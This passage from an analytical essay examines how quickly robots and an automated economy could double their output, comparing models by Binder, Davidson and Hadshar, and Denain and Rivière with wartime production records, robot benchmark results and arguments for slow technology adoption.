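The tripling looks too high. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of technical posts behind his essay, Binder notes that an American factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from its inputs than an average one. He attributes only about a third of that gap to things AI could plausibly fix, such as management and workers' education. Closing that third would raise an average factory's output by about 17%.

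### Robots that pay for themselves

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of the second stage in two ways. Both estimates assume today's hardware and a cheap, unlimited supply of AI that controls robots as skillfully as people control their own bodies.

The first method compares what factories cost with what they produce. If $K$ is the value of their buildings and machines and $V$ is the value they add in a year, the time they need to produce their own worth is

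$$T = \frac{K}{V}$$

American manufacturers own about $2.10 of buildings and machines for every dollar of value they add in a year, so $T$ is about two years. If each new machine started work at once and helped make the next, growth would compound and the doubling time would be 0.69 times $T$, or about 17 months. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that AI management could cut the two years by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. They ignore the cost of human labour in making machines, arguing that automated factories would make up for it by running day and night.

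The second method is to estimate how quickly a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running around the clock would work three times as many hours, and if it were also twice as productive as the average worker, it would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar figure of less than six months, using a $50,000 salary and a fivefold advantage.

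Davidson and Hadshar consider five months too short. The price of a robot covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because owners spread that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every five months, companies would have to build and pay for new factories at the same pace. Allowing for this raises the doubling time to one to two years, and cheaper design and management bring it back to about one. They are right to put less weight on this method than on the first, because it values a robot's work at today's wages. That is reasonable for the first thousand robots but not for the hundred-millionth, since so many robots would drive down the price of their work.

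The authors call their note rough. Its summary table gives a doubling time of about one year for both methods, but the appendix ends by putting the first doublings at "a few years". Companies had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when the note appeared. Reaching a billion from there would take 13 years if the number doubled every year, but 40 if it doubled every three.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. From experience curves in other industries, they estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes three, and the first doubling takes a year, then the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, the next three take nine months, and the total never exceeds six years. The number of robots would go from 100,000 to 100 trillion, roughly what they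 think sunlight could power, in just under six years. The calculation must leave something out, most obviously construction time.

### What 402 industries buy from each other

Binder's method depends much less on wages. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s to record what each industry buys from every other. The US government still compiles such tables, and the latest detailed set covers 402 industries in 2017. Binder combined them with data on the equipment each industry owns. In simplified form, the equation is

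$$x = Ax + Dx + B\frac{dx}{dt} + c$$

where $x$ lists the yearly output of every industry, $Ax$ is what industries use up as materials, $Dx$ replaces worn-out equipment, $B\,dx/dt$ goes into new capacity and $c$ is what people consume. With $c$ set to zero, the fastest steady growth comes from the mix of industries in which all of them grow at the same rate $g$. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it. For an economy with only one product, the answer is

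$$g = \frac{1 - a - d}{b}$$

where $a$ is the material used up per dollar of output, $d$ is the wear and $b$ is the equipment needed. Suppose a dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of equipment, and requires 70 cents' worth of equipment. That leaves 40 cents to reinvest, so $g$ is 0.57 a year and the economy doubles about every 15 months.

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates for the real tables, and those rates convert to these doubling times. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

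| What the calculation includes | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need twice the equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Binder's estimate of the doubling time is not very sensitive to the cost of robots. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, and factories run as they do now, the doubling time rises only from 1.2 to 2.1 years. How much people choose to consume matters much more, and he thinks competition between countries and companies would push them to reinvest most of their output.

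Critics of such models point out that steady exponential growth depends on an exact assumption. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the example of a formula in which output is proportional to capital raised to a power $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is exactly 1, growth continues at the same rate forever, and if it is slightly less, growth eventually fades. Binder's calculation depends on a similar assumption, that doubling every input doubles the output. The objection is right about the very long run but much weaker over twenty years. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the growth rate would halve only after capital had grown a thousandfold.

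A shortage of one crucial input could do more damage. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that companies could not double their output of advanced chips every year. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he concedes that he has not studied the problem in detail and that broad industry categories could hide such a shortage.

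Binder also asked how much faster the economy could grow if robots no longer had to work in factories designed for people. Dropping offices, staff services and long-lasting machinery, and using older methods that need less equipment, brings the doubling time down to between four and eight months. He is confident about the offices but much less sure about the machinery. The faster the growth, the more construction time matters. If new equipment starts producing only after a delay of $L$ years, the growth rate satisfies

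$$g = r\,e^{-gL}$$

where $r$ is the rate without any delay. An economy that would double every six months without delays takes about nine months if construction takes half a year. Making its equipment twice as productive would halve the first figure to three months, but the second would fall only to six.

### The first doubling takes longer

The one-year doubling time applies to an economy that has already built up the industries it needs to grow that fast. Machinery would make up 17% of its output, compared with about 1% of America's now, and construction would make up almost 20%, compared with 5%.

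The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change. Binder measures the size of the economy by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to expand. If consumption stays at today's level and there are no construction delays, utility output doubles in 4.3 years with factories running as they do now, and in 2.4 years with factories running day and night. With realistic delays, the first doubling takes about four years even if factories run day and night, and the next takes about two more. The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions within a few years, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth year if factories run day and night.

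Even on these optimistic assumptions, the first few years after capable robots appear would not look much like explosive growth. Binder expects prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machine tools and construction workers. He estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take about a decade from full automation.

### If people still run the factories

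In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) start from what companies produced in 2025. They leave out robots that build robots and assume that ordinary engineers and factory workers are in charge.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
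| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière don't trust the six-month figure for humanoids, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. They then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, which would cause a demand shock. They look at wars to judge how manufacturers would respond.

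| Case | Yearly growth before the shock | Yearly growth after it |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about level | 4.65-fold |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about level | 1.7-fold |

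In the cases judged most comparable, the war multiplied the yearly growth factor by between 1.4 and 2.2. Applying the same multipliers to humanoids gives 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030, up from perhaps 200,000 a year when the shock hits.

War production is a useful reference class for the first few years of a shock, but it doesn't test a longer forecast. American factories made about 48,000 aircraft in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. Growth slowed to about 12% in 1944, although a reader commenting on *How quickly could robots scale up* took the aircraft record to mean a roughly tenfold rise in the first year or two and a doubling every year after that.

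A new factory also doesn't produce at full speed when it opens. Ford started work on its Willow Run bomber plant near Detroit in 1941 and didn't reach its goal of one bomber an hour until 1944, although the government was paying and the company had decades of experience with assembly lines.

Denain and Rivière therefore checked the wartime rates against what a robot maker would need. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. A new factory in the West usually takes more than two years, though Ford converted an existing plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly twenty factories the size of Tesla's largest, about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 staff, none of which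 is a large number for the world's car industry.

Precision gears are harder to get. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so each major joint needs a reducer, a compact gearbox that trades speed for force. In the design Denain and Rivière costed, a humanoid uses six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in joints such as the hips. Manufacturers make about 3 million of these a year, enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year even if they were used for nothing else. Supplies of a second type, common in elbows, set the same limit. Most other parts, including cameras, batteries and bearings, are plentiful.

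Gear makers do not need ultra-clean rooms as chip factories do, and Chinese companies are already expanding. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 under current plans and to grow 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock. If robot makers insist on dexterous hands, each robot could need three or more times as many gear reducers.

They conclude that companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Output would have to grow about 2.5-fold every year from 2025 to reach 1.5 million, and 3.6-fold to reach 10 million.

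None of these figures is close to planet-wide deployment. If robots never wore out, the total number made would pass a billion in these years:

| Humanoids made per year at the end of 2030 | Output then doubles every year | Output then doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2039 | 2052 |
| 3 million | 2038 | 2049 |
| 10 million | 2037 | 2044 |

The average doubling time across the five types of robot is now three years. If output doubles every year after 2030, the sevenfold range in 2030 output changes the date by only two years. Doubling every three years instead delays it by 7 to 13 years. The argument that robots could build more robots bears on the doubling time, because human-run factories have rarely doubled their output every year for long.

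With yearly doubling, companies would also need to make about 700 million robots a year by the time they built the billionth, compared with about 90 million cars today. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates that half the weight of material now used in cars would be enough for about 840 million 80 kg robots a year. The car industry therefore handles enough material, but its suppliers make the wrong parts. On Denain and Rivière's parts list, that many robots would need about a thousand times as many reducers as the world now produces.

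### What robots can do in late 2026

The 2027 demand shock is an assumption, and recent tests give some idea of how near it is. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which AI language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practised each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

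Success varied sharply between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor delivered. But all the models together got a dish into the dishwasher rack in only five of 90 attempts, and none got any laundry to stay in the washing machine. A robot with these limits could not do most of the work in Binder's 402 industries.

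AI models are quickly getting better at controlling robots, though. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* found that language models mostly failed when controlling a robot's joints directly but did much better when supervising a controller trained in advance. In October, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four leading general models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and spatial judgement, but lost to a specialised model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

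By late November, language models held the top two places in a ranking by Playground, a company that evaluates robot systems. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system can do in at least 80% of attempts. That share was 43%, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that.

Playground calculates that if progress continues at its pace since September, the best system will within a year finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark, taking minutes and costing about $12 per task. Three months is a short trend, but forecasters who discounted fast progress in AI have often been wrong lately. The cost is less encouraging, because at the $30 an hour that Binder uses for human labour, $12 buys 24 minutes of a person's time, which is plenty to load a dishwasher. An 80% success rate is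 also low for work with many steps. A robot that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would complete a ten-step job about one time in nine.

Trials in working factories are more informative, because nobody can simplify the task for the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a trial of the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where humanoid robots made by the American company Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. They succeeded 96% of the time. Google did not say how many attempts this covered, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line was moving.

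If a car plant builds one car a minute and the robot supplies one bracket for each, a 4% failure rate means a mistake every 25 minutes on average, or about 19 in an eight-hour shift. Someone has to stand by to correct them, and that person could probably sort the brackets instead of the robot. Results outside the factory were less even. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking a mug off a hook and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model scored zero on the toolbox and sweeping tasks.

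Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes a roboticist who designed household challenges, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, that he expected to defeat the methods of the time because he thought they required a sense of touch. Robots passed the test within months using only cameras and simple grippers, after people had demonstrated each task hundreds of times by remote control. If simple hands are good enough for most work, the gear shortage will be less of a constraint, because manufacturers will need far fewer reducers than for hands like Tesla's, which have about 50 actuators each.

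### The case for slow spread

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument on the other side. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform economies over decades. In their view, it takes time to turn better AI methods into useful products, and more time for those products to change how people work, because companies have to reorganise, workers have to learn new roles, and regulators have to decide what to allow.

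Factory electrification is a good example of slow deployment. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the flow of work. Electric motors took about forty years from the first central power stations to supply half of the mechanical power in American factories.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers can learn how reliable a system is in risky settings only by using it there, a little at a time. Driverless cars fit this pattern, since Waymo still provides only a tiny fraction as many rides as Uber six years after Waymo opened its first public service.

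One of the speakers in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* applies similar reasoning to humanoids. He thinks they are nowhere near good enough yet, and that once there is a fully capable prototype, it would take 10 to 20 years to build between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Going from 100,000 robots to a billion in that time means doubling every 9 to 18 months, so he nearly agrees with believers in an industrial explosion about the speed after the prototype. They disagree much more about when the prototype will arrive.

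Binder replies that slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion. He argues that nobody knows whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of diffusion is "a rounding error" next to that uncertainty. He expects AGI to enter companies more like newly hired skilled workers than like cars or trains, which needed roads and tracks. If a few jobs prove impossible to automate, people can move into them from the jobs that are automated. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. Regulation would slow deployment, but a state that banned the robots would fall behind as its neighbours got rich.

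This argument answers the claim that an industrial explosion will never happen, but it doesn't support a forecast with a date. A forecast that something will be in use across the planet by 2046 is false if deployment takes ten years longer. The comparison with skilled workers also assumes that AI can fit into existing work as they do, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. A new electrician understands the job on the first morning and knows when to ask for help. But if an AI handles 70% of the job and makes strange mistakes on the rest, the company has to redesign the work around it, as factory owners did with electric motors.

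Binder's twentyfold figure has a similar weakness, because it holds only if people can move freely into the remaining tasks. A laid-off accountant, for example, cannot quickly become one of the few people able to commission a chip factory.

However, the slow-spread argument draws on technologies that people had to install and learn to use, and robots that could install themselves and teach other robots would need less human installation and learning. Adoption lags have also shortened in recent decades, which supports Binder's view, at least for software. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to settle the question. It concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it, which still seems about right.

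### Which numbers anyone has measured

The three estimates combine solid statistics with guesses about machines that do not exist.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| What industries buy from each other, and the equipment they own | US government data, mostly for 2017 |
| Manufacturing output compared with capital | US government data for 2022 |
| Growth of wartime production | Historical records |
| Time to build a car factory | Finished projects |
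| Yearly output of robots and reducers | Estimates from incomplete public data |
| $30,000 for a robot that can do a worker's job | Car-industry costs and company targets; nobody sells one |
| Robots work day and night as well as good human workers | Assumption |
| AI management speeds up factories by a factor of two to four | Assumption |
| A demand shock at the end of 2027 | Assumption, chosen for illustration |

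The measured inputs mainly determine how fast industry could grow once the robots work. These inputs agree fairly well, so different methods give similar doubling times. Binder's work and Davidson and Hadshar's are not fully independent, though, because he suggested their first method to them. In all three, whether and when the robots will work is purely an assumption.

No one has a good way to estimate that date. A formula can mislead badly because its result depends heavily on its assumptions. In an example from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), AI automates a mental task after about 11.5 years and a physical one after 92. The gap of about 80 years assumes that the physical task needs ten million times as much computing and that the supply of computing grows by about 22% a year. If the supply doubled every year, the gap would be 23 years.

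Surveys are probably a better guide to when capable robots will arrive, though they ask about office work. The median answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to master physical work later. If capable robots arrived as early as 2039, Binder's figures suggest that American electricity output could double by about 2043 and again by about 2045. Experts have recently underestimated AI, so 20% may well be too low. Even so, meeting a mid-2040s deadline with self-building robots depends on their arriving early, which needs evidence separate from the doubling time.
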